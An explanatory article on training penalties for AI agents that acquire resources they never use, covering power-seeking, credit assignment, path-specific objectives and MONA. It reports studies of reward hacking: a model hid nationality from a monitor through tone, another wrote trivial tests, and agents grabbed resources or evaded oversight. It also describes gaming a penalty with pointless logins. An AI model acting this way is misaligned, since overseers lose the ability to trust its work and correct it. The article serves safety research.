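# Hindsight and counterfactual credit assignment for penalties on resources acquired but never used

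## What is a penalty for resources acquired but never used?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. One complete run of a task is called an episode. Many agents now consist of a language model that operates a computer through commands and software tools. During an episode, such an agent may acquire resources it did not have at the start, such as a server, a permission, money, or access to a tool. A retrospective acquisition penalty reduces the agent's reward for each resource it acquired but did not use. The trainer can set the penalty only after the episode ends, because the agent could still use the resource until then. By that time, the acquisition decision, the step at which the agent took or requested the resource, may be hundreds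 of steps in the past.

### Why designers might want one

Money, computing power and access make almost any goal easier to reach. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) identifies Nick Bostrom's 2012 thesis as the leading statement of this idea. Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent can also learn to acquire resources during training. If requesting a spare server does not reduce its reward and occasionally turns a failed episode into a success, training sometimes reinforces the request and never discourages it.

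In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) listed "power aversion" among the open problems of AI safety. They wanted ways to keep models from gaining more power than necessary, and suggested that other models might measure the power an agent seeks and apply a penalty for it. They also cited the principle of least privilege from security engineering, under which an agent should hold only the permissions its task requires. They offered no formula. A penalty for resources acquired but never used is one narrow, countable version of their proposal, since power includes much more than unused resources.

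Thorstad doubts that Bostrom's thesis is strong enough to support arguments about catastrophe. Money would help a person achieve many goals, but this does not show that the person would rob a bank, because people have other goals too. The same may be true of artificial agents. Thorstad is disputing the claim that agents will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. A penalty on idle resources can be justified without that claim, because an unused administrator's password is one more thing a thief could steal, whatever the agent's reason for requesting it.

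*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an early demonstration of needless acquisition in a maze game. The agent collects keys, uses up one key to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. It was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. There it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

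A penalty on idle keys would probably have done little to prevent this, because keys were scarce in the training mazes and few would have stayed idle. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give the general result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training stops within some small distance of the best achievable average return. If the share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from a substitute is no larger than that distance, training can produce an agent that pursues the substitute. They propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, without changing the reward. A penalty on idle resources also depends on the choice of tasks, because the agent can learn nothing from it on tasks that leave no room for surplus.

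*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven language models control of a Linux machine for 2,800 tasks and looked for attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required. After human checks, the rates ranged from 0 to 5.56% per model. The highest, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, was partly due to hallucinated instructions. Resource acquisition alone averaged 0.87% before those checks. The behaviour was more common when the agent struggled, appearing in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those finished within five. These figures may be low, because the judging model was told to overlook needless use of administrator rights where that is common practice. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

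Reinforcement learning also does not seem to increase power-seeking tendencies steadily. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 successive versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 prompts. The share of answers that voiced power-seeking or deceptive reasoning was 25.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning, reached 46.1% about 200 steps into reinforcement learning, and ended at 11.8%. Part of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The prompts concern topics like shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception, so the result is only loosely relevant to unused resources such as spare servers. Overall, the evidence supports the penalty as a precaution against a fault that is real but uncommon in tests so far.

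### The penalty and the running example

The penalty has a simple form:

C = λ × (number of items acquired and unused)

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty for each item acquired but never used. At λ = 1, an agent that acquired three tools and used one of them receives a penalty of 2 at the end of the episode. The penalty depends on whether the agent used what it acquired, not on whether the task required it. An agent that never acquired a server the task required therefore receives no penalty for that, though it may fail the task. In practice it is hard to decide what counts as use (does one login suffice?), and the discussion that follows assumes a rule that settles this.

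For example, an agent might request a spare server early in its task, with probability p. The task will need the server with probability q = 0.2, but the agent cannot tell in advance whether it will. If the agent has the server and the task needs it, the agent uses it and receives a reward of B = 10. If the agent has the server but never uses it, it receives a penalty of λ = 1. Without the server, its reward is zero whether or not the task needs one.

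| | Task needs the server (20%) | Task does not need it (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acquires the server | +10 | −1 |
| Agent does without | 0 | 0 |

Acquiring the resource earns 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, and doing without it earns 0, so an agent that maximizes average reward should always request the resource. Yet four in five acquisitions end with a penalty, and a reviewer who judged each episode by its outcome rather than by what the agent could expect would call those acquisitions mistakes.

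### What researchers have trained so far

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on this exact penalty. Studies of long-delayed rewards mostly reward agents for acquiring things that prove useful, such as a key that later opens a door, and don't penalize them for acquiring things they never use. Recent experiments on language-model agents are closer, but each penalizes something slightly different.

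The closest existing penalty is in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026). Tu and Tu score every action on six kinds of authority, including writing data, reading secrets and reaching outside the system, and keep the episode's highest score on each. They set in advance how much authority is enough for each task, and anything above that limit lowers the final reward, with a weight of 0.20 against 0.60 for completing the task. After training on 1,500 tasks, a small model completed 98.48% of test episodes safely, up from 64.36%, and overstepped its authority in 0.79% of them, down from 4.56%. Those results are from the best of three training runs; on a smaller test set, that run reached 97.63% and the other two about 86%. The penalty applies to authority that an action exercises or attempts to exercise, so a permission that the agent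 obtained but never used would add nothing beyond whatever the request itself involved.

Two other projects also penalise the wrong use of tools. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a second language model judges whether the question required each tool call, and the agent is penalised for every needless call at the step where it makes it. This penalty can be immediate because the judge can assess a call as soon as the agent makes it, whereas nobody can know when an agent acquires a resource whether it will stay idle. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes training that teaches agents to exhaust low-privilege tools before turning to more powerful ones. It addresses poor choices between tools, where the agent does use the tool it chooses.

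*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies acquisition under uncertain need. Its method goes down a ranked list of tools and decides where to stop before the agent has run any of them. In live tests, it cut the number of tools on offer from 7 to 4.4 with about the same task success. However, it penalizes every acquired tool, including those the agent goes on to use. Under that rule, the spare server in the example would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.0 instead of 1.2, since the agent would incur the penalty even when the server saved the task. The stopping rule also learns from past tasks labelled with the right answer, so the method doesn't need to trace a late penalty back to an early decision.

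The reward itself can cause an agent to acquire resources it never uses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) discusses the training of Kimi K2.5, a model that can start helper agents and hand them parts of a task. A bonus for parallel work can lead such a model to start helpers that do nothing useful, so its designers added another reward term to counter this. A helper that never does any work is effectively a resource acquired but never used. But the added term corrects for a bonus that the designers introduced themselves, and both fade to zero during training.

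*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues, 2026) may provide the setting most ready for the missing experiment. In it, a small model learns by reinforcement which servers to open and which tool descriptions to load into its limited working memory. Its reward combines scores for completing the task, choosing suitable tools, relying on their output and filling in their settings correctly, but includes no explicit penalty for descriptions that were loaded and never used. C would be easy to add to that reward because the logs already contain what the agent loaded and what it called.

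### How training learns from a late charge

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the running example it comes down to the single number p. The return is the sum of rewards and penalties from a given step to the end of the episode, so the return of the request is +10 or −1. A large family of training methods follows the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the action probabilities so that the expected return rises:

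∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ]

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the agent, and J(θ) for the expected return they produce. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability of choosing action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in θ that would make this action more likely. Gₜ is the return from step t, and b(sₜ) is a baseline, an expected return that the trainer subtracts from the actual return. E is an average over many episodes, and Σₜ is a sum over the steps of each episode. Every action the agent took becomes more likely if the bracket on the right is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the bracket's size.

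REINFORCE, the basic method of this family, sets the baseline to zero and credits every action with the whole return that followed it. The return minus the baseline is called the advantage. If p = 0.5, the average return of an episode is 0.6. With that as the baseline, a request that proves useful has an advantage of 9.4, a request that ends in an idle server has −1.6, and not requesting has −0.6. The average advantage of requesting, over useful and idle cases, is +0.6, which is 1.2 above not requesting, the correct difference. A baseline that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. It is meant to reduce the scatter between episodes, but it helps only slightly in this example, because most of the scatter comes from whether the task will need the server, which the agent cannot know when it makes the request.

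That scatter is the variance of the returns from an acquisition, which have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A trainer would need about 120 acquisitions before the average settled to within roughly 0.4 of its true value. Bias is the error that remains however many episodes are averaged. A trainer who counted the penalties but not the rescued tasks would estimate the value of acquiring at −0.8 instead of 1.2, and more episodes would not correct the estimate.

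A real episode contains many decisions besides the request, so it is hard to work out how much each one contributed to a later reward or penalty. This is the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". They add that luck is hard to tell from good judgement when feedback is late, noisy and gives few clues to its causes. Suppose the agent requests the server at step 3, opens a harmless file at step 90, and receives a penalty of 1 when the episode ends at step 200. Under REINFORCE, the penalty enters the return for opening the file as well as the return for the request.

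Any method that must learn from the penalty has to deal with variance, bias and delay. Variance is a problem because a single idle server or lucky rescue moves the estimate by far more than the 1.2 that training has to detect. Methods that replace the noisy return with a steadier substitute risk bias, since the substitute may systematically penalize the acquisition too much or too little. The penalty also arrives only when the episode is over, so the method has to connect it to one request among everything the agent did before and after.

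## What does such a penalty teach an agent under ordinary training?

Under REINFORCE, the penalty for an idle server enters the agent's learning as one more term in the return. A policy network does not store the request probability p directly. It computes an unbounded number x, called a logit, and converts it into a probability through p = 1/(1 + e^−x). Training adjusts x. For a yes-or-no choice of this kind, the term ∇ log π equals 1 − p when the agent makes the request and −p when it does not. At p = 0.5, with no baseline, the three possible episodes change x by these amounts (times a common step size):

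- The agent requests the server and uses it (10% of episodes): 0.5 × 10 = +5
- The agent requests the server and leaves it idle (40%): 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5
- The agent makes no request (50%): −0.5 × 0 = 0

The average change in x is 0.1 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.3. For any p, it is p(1 − p) × 1.2, where 1.2 is the difference in value between requesting and not requesting, and p(1 − p) is largest when the agent is equally likely to do either. Training therefore makes requests more likely, even though four in five requests lower x.

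### An upfront fee with the same average

Suppose the trainer replaced the penalty with a fixed deduction from the reward, applied at the moment of each request whether or not the agent later used the server. A deduction of λ(1 − q) = 0.8 would equal the average penalty per request.

| | Server used (20%) | Server idle (80%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 if idle | +10 | −1 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
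| Fee of 0.8 on every request | +9.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

The average change in x is +0.3 under both rules. REINFORCE follows the average change, so with enough episodes it trains the same agent either way. Judging acquisitions by hindsight is fair on average, even to an agent that could not have known better, because the average penalty matches the risk it took. Hindsight does add noise, here 21% more variance.

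The penalty also has an advantage over the fee, because the trainer does not have to estimate q, which in practice varies with the situation. If an error message early in the task raises the chance of needing the server to 60%, the expected penalty falls to 0.4. If the task looks routine and the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is 0.95. To set the equivalent fee, the trainer would need to know q in every situation in which the agent might make a request.

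The equivalence holds only for averages, so an agent also trained to avoid risk can behave differently under the two rules. Suppose the objective is the mean return minus c times its standard deviation. With the fee, requesting the server is worthwhile if c is below 1.2/4.0 = 0.30. With the penalty, the limit is 1.2/4.4 = 0.27. If c is between those values, the agent requests the server under the fee and declines it under the penalty, although the average charge is the same. Training that divides each return by the spread within a group of episodes, which is common for language models, also optimizes something other than the plain average.

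Small samples can also mislead the agent. In a batch of five acquisitions, the chance that all five stay idle is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and requesting then looks like a mistake. The fee does not fix this, because the low return comes mostly from the missing reward of 10. But the penalty and the fee can give average returns of opposite sign on the same data. In a batch of twelve acquisitions with a single use, which happens about one time in five, the average return is −0.08 under the penalty and +0.03 under the fee.

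### How many episodes it takes

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the returns divided by the square root of their number. To be reasonably sure that acquiring is worth more than nothing, a trainer might want the true mean of 1.2 to lie two standard errors above zero, which requires a standard error of 0.6:

n = (4.4 / 0.6)² ≈ 54 acquiring episodes

This is a modest number, but it assumes that the server is the only thing that affects the return. Suppose the rest of the task ends in success or failure with equal probability, and success earns 40. That alone gives the return a standard deviation of 20, although it has nothing to do with the server. Variances of independent sources add up, so the total is 4.4² + 20² ≈ 419, and

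n = 419.4 / 0.6² ≈ 1,165 acquiring episodes

The trainer now needs more than twenty times as many episodes, and all of the increase comes from events that the request did not influence. The figure of 1,165 applies only if the trainer already knows what the agent earns on average without the server. If the trainer must also estimate that average from noisy episodes, it needs about 2,280 episodes with the server and as many without it.

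*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) attributes this weakness to methods like REINFORCE in general: most of what happens after an action has other causes. If the agent could tell at the start that a task was easy, a baseline would correct for the difference between easy and hard tasks, but it cannot correct for a coin toss that comes later. Replaying the episode without the server, but with the same random outcomes, could remove the effect of the coin toss too.

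Two other factors increase the amount of data needed. First, an episode without a request gives no evidence of what the server would have been worth, so an agent that requests it only 5% of the time needs about 23,300 episodes to produce 1,165 acquisitions. Second, the required number of acquisitions grows as the penalty approaches the break-even point, which is λ = 2.5 in this example. At λ = 2, the mean return from acquiring is only 0.4. For that mean to lie two standard errors above zero, the trainer needs 576 acquisitions without the unrelated noise and about 10,600 with it. A designer who sets λ carefully, to discourage wasteful requests but not useful ones, will tend to create many cases this close to breaking even.

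### The early-training trap

Acquiring pays on average only if qB is greater than λ(1 − q), which rearranges to

q > λ / (B + λ) = 1/11 ≈ 9%

In the running example q is 20%, well above the threshold. That figure assumes the agent uses the server whenever the task needs it, but an agent early in training may not know how. If it succeeds in using the server in only a fraction u of the episodes that need one, q is 0.2u and the average return from acquiring is 2.2u − 1, which is negative until u reaches about 45%. Without the penalty, the average return would be 2u, which is never negative, so even an unskilled agent would have no reason to stop requesting the server.

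The danger is that the agent gives up the server before it learns what the server is for. If the trainer gives the agent a second logit for using the server, the average changes are

- to the logit for acquiring: p(1 − p)(2.2u − 1)
- to the logit for using: 2.2 × p × u(1 − u)

Both contain p, because the agent can practise using the server only in episodes where it has one. Learning to use the server therefore slows as requests become rarer. If the agent starts by requesting the server half the time and using it successfully in 25% of the episodes that need it, and training follows these averages exactly, p drops to about 44% before use improves enough for p to rise again. If the initial success rate is 5% instead, p falls to about 0.16%, or one request in some 600 episodes, before it rises. A real training run, with a limited budget and noisy samples, would probably end before that recovery,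 and the agent would have settled on never acquiring the server, for a return of 0 instead of 1.2.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports a trap of this kind in a maze with an invisible path. The agent must find the path by trial and error, and every wrong step sends it back to the start. With a reward for success alone, six network designs solved between 6% and 20% of mazes. Adding a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, where 128 is the maximum length of an episode, left the best possible behaviour unchanged, because an agent that knows the path never incurs the penalty. But success fell to zero for all six designs, averaged over ten training runs each. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar observations brought the five designs with memory back to between 13% and 59%. The sixth, which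 could not remember the path, stayed at or near zero. This penalty falls on exploratory steps rather than on an idle server, but the structure is similar because the agent is penalised for its attempts before it has learned how they can be useful.

Language-model agents seem prone to the same problem. *CARE-PO* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a conventional efficiency reward collapsed partway through training towards making no tool calls. The paper's own method avoided the collapse with the same learning rate and number of steps. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tools early in training may produce agents that avoid tools instead of learning when they help. Both papers concern penalties on tool calls, including useful ones, so a penalty on idle resources alone should be somewhat gentler.

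Penalties do not always narrow what an agent tries, however. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two agents trained from the same base model with identical settings, except that one also received a penalty worth 1/40 of the reward for success. The penalised agent explored more broadly, and its success rate was higher after the first 50 training steps. This may be partly because the penalty was small and partly because of what it penalised. At 1/40 of B, the penalty on an idle server would be 0.25, and the threshold for q would drop from 9% to 2.4%.

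An obvious remedy is to start with no penalty and phase it in. The best evidence for this comes from *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which penalised simulated robots for jerky movement and raised the penalty linearly from zero to its full weight over training. It compared this with constant penalties at half and full weight, on three robots and two training algorithms. The gradual penalty earned the highest return in five of the six settings. The clearest result was for a four-legged robot called Ant under one of the algorithms, where the gradual penalty gave a return of 4,251, against 3,129 at constant half weight, 2,572 at constant full weight and 3,656 with no penalty. That was the only setting in which the confidence intervals did not overlap, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Smoothness is also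 easier to learn than restraint in acquiring resources, because a robot can observe its own jerkiness from one step to the next.

In the server example, a linear phase-in would gradually raise the success rate the agent needs. A tenth of the way through training, the agent would need to use the server successfully in 5% of the episodes that need it. Halfway through it would need 24%, and at the end 45%. This gives the agent time to improve, but also time to form a habit of acquiring. While acquiring carries no penalty, training pushes p towards 1 for any resource that is occasionally useful. Every later change to the logit is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. If the full penalty then makes some of those resources not worth acquiring, the agent will be slow to give them up.

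*LightSearcher* (2025) protects useful calls differently, by penalising extra tool calls only on questions that the model can answer correctly without tools. The corresponding rule for servers would waive the penalty on tasks that need a server, even if the agent acquired one and didn't use it. This would help only a little, because most of the penalties come from tasks that never needed a server, and those would remain. The return from acquiring becomes 2u − 0.8, so u must still reach 40%, instead of 45%, for the agent to break even. The rule is more useful when the agent can tell before it acts whether a task needs the resource, as it often can with a question it already knows how to answer.

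### Two ways to avoid the penalty

So far the task has decided whether the agent uses the server. Most real agents have some control over this. Let q now stand for the agent's own probability of using a server it holds, with a separate logit for that choice. Leaving the task reward aside, the average penalty is λp(1 − q), and the agent can lower it by acquiring less or by using more. REINFORCE pushes in both directions at once:

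- towards restraint, on the acquiring logit: λ(1 − q) × p(1 − p)
- towards use, on the using logit: λp × q(1 − q)

At λ = 1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the push towards restraint is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, and the push towards use is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The designer intended the penalty to teach restraint, but it pushes the agent five times as hard towards using what it acquires. In general, the ratio of the push towards use to the push towards restraint is q/(1 − p), so the push towards use is stronger whenever p + q > 1. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the push towards restraint is 2.5 times as strong. The push towards use is much stronger for an agent that acquires nearly everything, which is also the agent that most needs restraint. Phasing in the penalty can make this worse, because p is already high when the full penalty applies.

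Some of the extra use may be good, since an agent that had overlooked a sensible use for a server it holds is now more likely to find it. But a single pointless login avoids the penalty just as well as real work does.

One remedy is to keep the penalty out of the updates for use decisions. The trainer records separate returns for the task reward and the penalty in each episode. REINFORCE then uses their sum to update acquisition decisions, but only the task return to update use decisions. The penalty's push towards restraint remains 0.045, and its push towards use falls from 0.225 to zero. The agent still learns from the task reward to use the server where this helps with the task.

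This has several costs:

- The agent loses a reason to make good use of what it already has. If it could finish a task equally well with or without the spare server, the penalty would have tipped it towards the server it had already acquired.
- The combined update is no longer the gradient of any single score. Ordinary policy gradients come with the assurance that a small enough step in the average direction raises the expected return, penalty included. The blocked update gives no such assurance.
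- The trainer must label every decision as an acquisition, a use or neither. In a language model the same network weights produce all of them, so an update meant for acquisitions can still change how the agent uses things.
- The agent still pays less at the acquisition decision if it uses more, for whatever reason. If q rose to 0.99 through logins that achieve nothing, the push towards restraint would shrink from 0.045 to 0.0009. Blocking removes the incentive for such logins but still honours them when they happen.

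### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a causal answer to the last of these problems. It considers "delicate" parts of an environment, such as a person's political opinions, where the right reward is hard to specify and deliberate interference can easily do harm. In a diagram of causes and effects, the agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. The paper proposes that the trainer cut this path by computing the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour, whatever the agent actually did to it.

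In their smallest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent evaluates each action as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing from pushing and takes the long route. It still observes where the person actually is, so it takes the short route if the person has already fallen in by accident. Its low return is intentional because the reward in this example omits what the designers care about most.

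In the server example, the trainer has to choose carefully which record of use to calculate the penalty from. The default might be an earlier version of the agent, trained without any penalty, that would use a spare server 20% of the time. The trainer calculates the penalty as if that version had controlled the server after the request. The average penalty is then 0.8 per request, however often the new agent logs in, so it is equivalent to the upfront fee again. At p = 0.9 the push towards restraint is 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072, and it stays there even if q rises to 0.99. But the penalty also gives the agent no credit for real improvements. If the agent learns to put half its servers to good use, the trainer still penalizes it as if 80% stood idle, until someone updates the default.

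To apply this to single episodes rather than only on average, the trainer has to know what the earlier version would have done in the same episode. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally cannot identify such effects beyond a single time step, though they are available in a simulator or under extra assumptions. A second limitation is that removing an incentive does not prevent side effects. In a simulated recommendation system, the researchers treated users' preferences as delicate. Three versions of their method slowed the drift in those preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them. Similarly, an agent with no incentive to log in pointlessly may still do so out of habit.

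### MONA

A more drastic approach cuts the connection between each action and everything that comes later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it against reward hacking that takes several steps, where an agent earns a high reward through a plan that its designers would reject if they understood it. MONA reinforces an action only for the reward at that step plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on:

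reward for an action = immediate reward + approval

The overseer must base the score on predicted consequences, not on what later happened. The researchers use the same kind of causal diagram as the path-specific work to prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive, when it chooses an action, to control any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

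MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that earned reward for passing them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, its test used an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but the MONA model's programs did better on separate, thorough tests. Each result covers ten training runs.

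In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored roughly that in all five runs. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score barely changed.

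The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures from the data released with the original experiment. Ordinary training produced the camera trick in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the trick appeared in 0.0% of cases and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. The MONA figures depend on a perfect overseer, which the original researchers could construct because the grid is simple. When Heath replaced the overseer with learned classifiers, the best run still showed no camera trick, but it produced the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals and most were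 done only once, so the agent may have avoided the trick mainly because it had learned very little.

If a trainer applied MONA to the server without changes, the penalty would never reach the request, because it arrives at the end of the episode and MONA passes nothing back. The overseer would have to include it in the approval score as a forecast. An overseer who expects the agent to use the server with probability q̂ would score the request at

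10q̂ − 1 × (1 − q̂) = 11q̂ − 1

With a correct forecast of 20%, the request scores 1.2, the true average, without any noise from the task. This largely removes the sample-size problem. It also largely removes the penalty's push towards pointless use, because logging in later can no longer change the request's score. Bias in the forecast remains a problem. If the overseer puts the chance of use at 5%, the request scores −0.45, and the agent learns to do without the server however many episodes it sees. The forecast doesn't need to be precise, though, as long as it falls on the correct side of 9%.

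An overseer who tried to improve the forecast by checking whether the agent eventually used the server would recreate ordinary training, along with the incentive to log in. Farquhar and colleagues tested a related shortcut in the loan setting. They had a frozen copy of the model complete the task from each summary and used the copy's result as the approval score. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions.

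MONA also gives up some performance, because the agent learns only those long-term plans whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. Only with a perfect overseer would it find the best possible policy. An acquisition that looks odd but proves very useful forty steps later would earn no approval. The method also doesn't prevent faults that take a single step, such as a useless login that the overseer mistakes for progress. The researchers advise against using MONA for current systems because they think today's reward hacking is usually detectable and limited in harm. For a penalty on idle servers, blocking the gradient at use decisions is a much smaller change to ordinary training than MONA, but nobody seems to have tested either remedy on this problem.

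## How can a late penalty reach an early decision?

REINFORCE connects a late penalty to an early request within a single episode, but its estimates have high variance. Methods with lower-variance estimates have to pass the penalty back through every step in between, and discounting can shrink it to almost nothing before it reaches the request.

### What delay does to a penalty

Many trainers give distant rewards less weight than near ones. They multiply each reward by a factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, for every step of delay:

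Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps about 0.7%. Suppose requesting a server brings a reward of 10 about 50 steps later if the task needs it, or a penalty of 1 after 500 steps if it sits idle. At the time of the request, the reward is worth 6.05 and the penalty 0.0066. Discounting therefore lowers the break-even chance of use from 9% to 0.1%, so the agent learns to acquire almost anything.

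The trainer could raise λ to compensate, but offsetting 500 steps of delay takes a λ of 152, and with that λ the discounted penalty would be 56 in an episode that ended after 100 steps. It is simpler to drop the discount by setting γ to 1. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) points out that this is possible when episodes have a fixed maximum length, because the return cannot then grow without limit.

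Delay causes a different problem in temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that estimate the value of each situation or action. One-step versions do not wait for the final return. They move each estimate part of the way towards the next reward plus the next estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × next estimate − old estimate)

If a penalty arrives at step 200, the first episode changes only the estimate for step 200, the second also changes the one for step 199, and so on. The estimate for a request at step 3 does not change until episode 198, even if every episode follows the same path. With a learning rate of α = 0.1 and no discount, half of the penalty takes about 1,980 episodes to reach the request, and almost none of it has arrived after 1,500. Practical versions pass credit back several steps at a time, which shortens the delay but does not remove it.

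### Charging at acquisition and refunding at use

A simple way to shorten the delay is to charge λ when the agent acquires an item and refund λ when it first uses the item. An agent that acquires three tools and uses one then receives three charges and one refund, a total of −2 at λ = 1, exactly as under the final penalty. In general:

−λ × (items acquired) + λ × (items acquired and used) = −λ × (items acquired and unused)

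Charging the penalty at acquisition and refunding it on use requires a record of what the agent holds and a definition of use that a program can check during the episode. With a final penalty, a reviewer could still decide afterwards what counted as use. The record also has to prevent repeated refunds. If the penalty were 1 and every login refunded it, a server with five logins would earn a net reward of 4, and the agent would learn to acquire servers just to log in to them. Releasing an unused server should not earn a refund, because the agent still acquired it without using it.

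A one-step learner now registers the charge immediately at the request, but the reward for a rescued task still propagates back as slowly as before. Until that reward reaches the request, which may take hundreds of episodes, the learner estimates the value of requesting the server at −1, when the true value is +1.2. This makes the early-training trap worse for this kind of learner.

For REINFORCE without a discount, the request's return and its standard deviation of 4.4 are the same as before. Returns from later steps shift by a constant. Suppose the agent opens a harmless file at step 90 while it holds an idle server. Counting only the penalty, the return from that step used to be −1 if the server stayed idle and 0 if the agent used it later. Those returns are now 0 and +1. The gap between them is unchanged, so the variance is too, and a baseline that takes the agent's holdings into account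 removes the shift. The size of the incentive for a pointless login is also unchanged, though a one-step learner will find it sooner because the refund is immediate.

### The potential function behind the refund

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a trainer can add rewards without changing which policy is best. They allow any added reward of this form:

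F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ (phi) is a potential, a number that depends only on the situation, and s and s′ are the situations before and after a step. If the potential is zero once the episode is over, the discounted sum of these additions over the whole episode is −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting potential, whatever the agent does. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition may make a worse policy look best, unless the trainer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of added rewards to additions that lacked this form. A refund for every login would also lack it.

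For idle resources, the potential is

Φ(s) = −λ × n(s)

where n(s) is the number of items the agent has acquired and not yet used. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the additions are:

- at the request: 0.99 × (−1) − 0 = −0.99
- at each later step while the server stays idle: 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = +0.01
- at the first use: 0 + 1 = +1
- at the end, if the server is still idle: 0 + 1 = +1, which cancels the final penalty of −1

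This is the charge and refund again, with a small repayment at every idle step. If the server stays idle for 500 steps, the repayments return almost the entire charge, and the discounted total is −0.0066, exactly what the final penalty was worth at the time of the request. Exact shaping therefore preserves the small weight that discounting gives to distant penalties, which the designer probably didn't want. If the trainer leaves out the repayments, an idle server is penalized the full 1, but a server used 100 steps after the request is still penalized 0.63, because the refund is worth only 0.37 by then. With γ = 1 there are no repayments, and both problems disappear.

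Wiewiora (2011) showed that, for several common learning algorithms, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as starting the value estimates at the potential and adding no rewards. Charging and refunding is therefore equivalent to starting training with an estimate that each idle item will cost λ. In the running example the true average is 0.8λ, so a potential of −0.8λ per idle item would be more accurate. The designer would then charge 0.8λ at the request, refund it at the first use, and charge another 0.2λ at the end if the server was still idle. But the right figure varies with the task, and a designer would rarely know it in advance.

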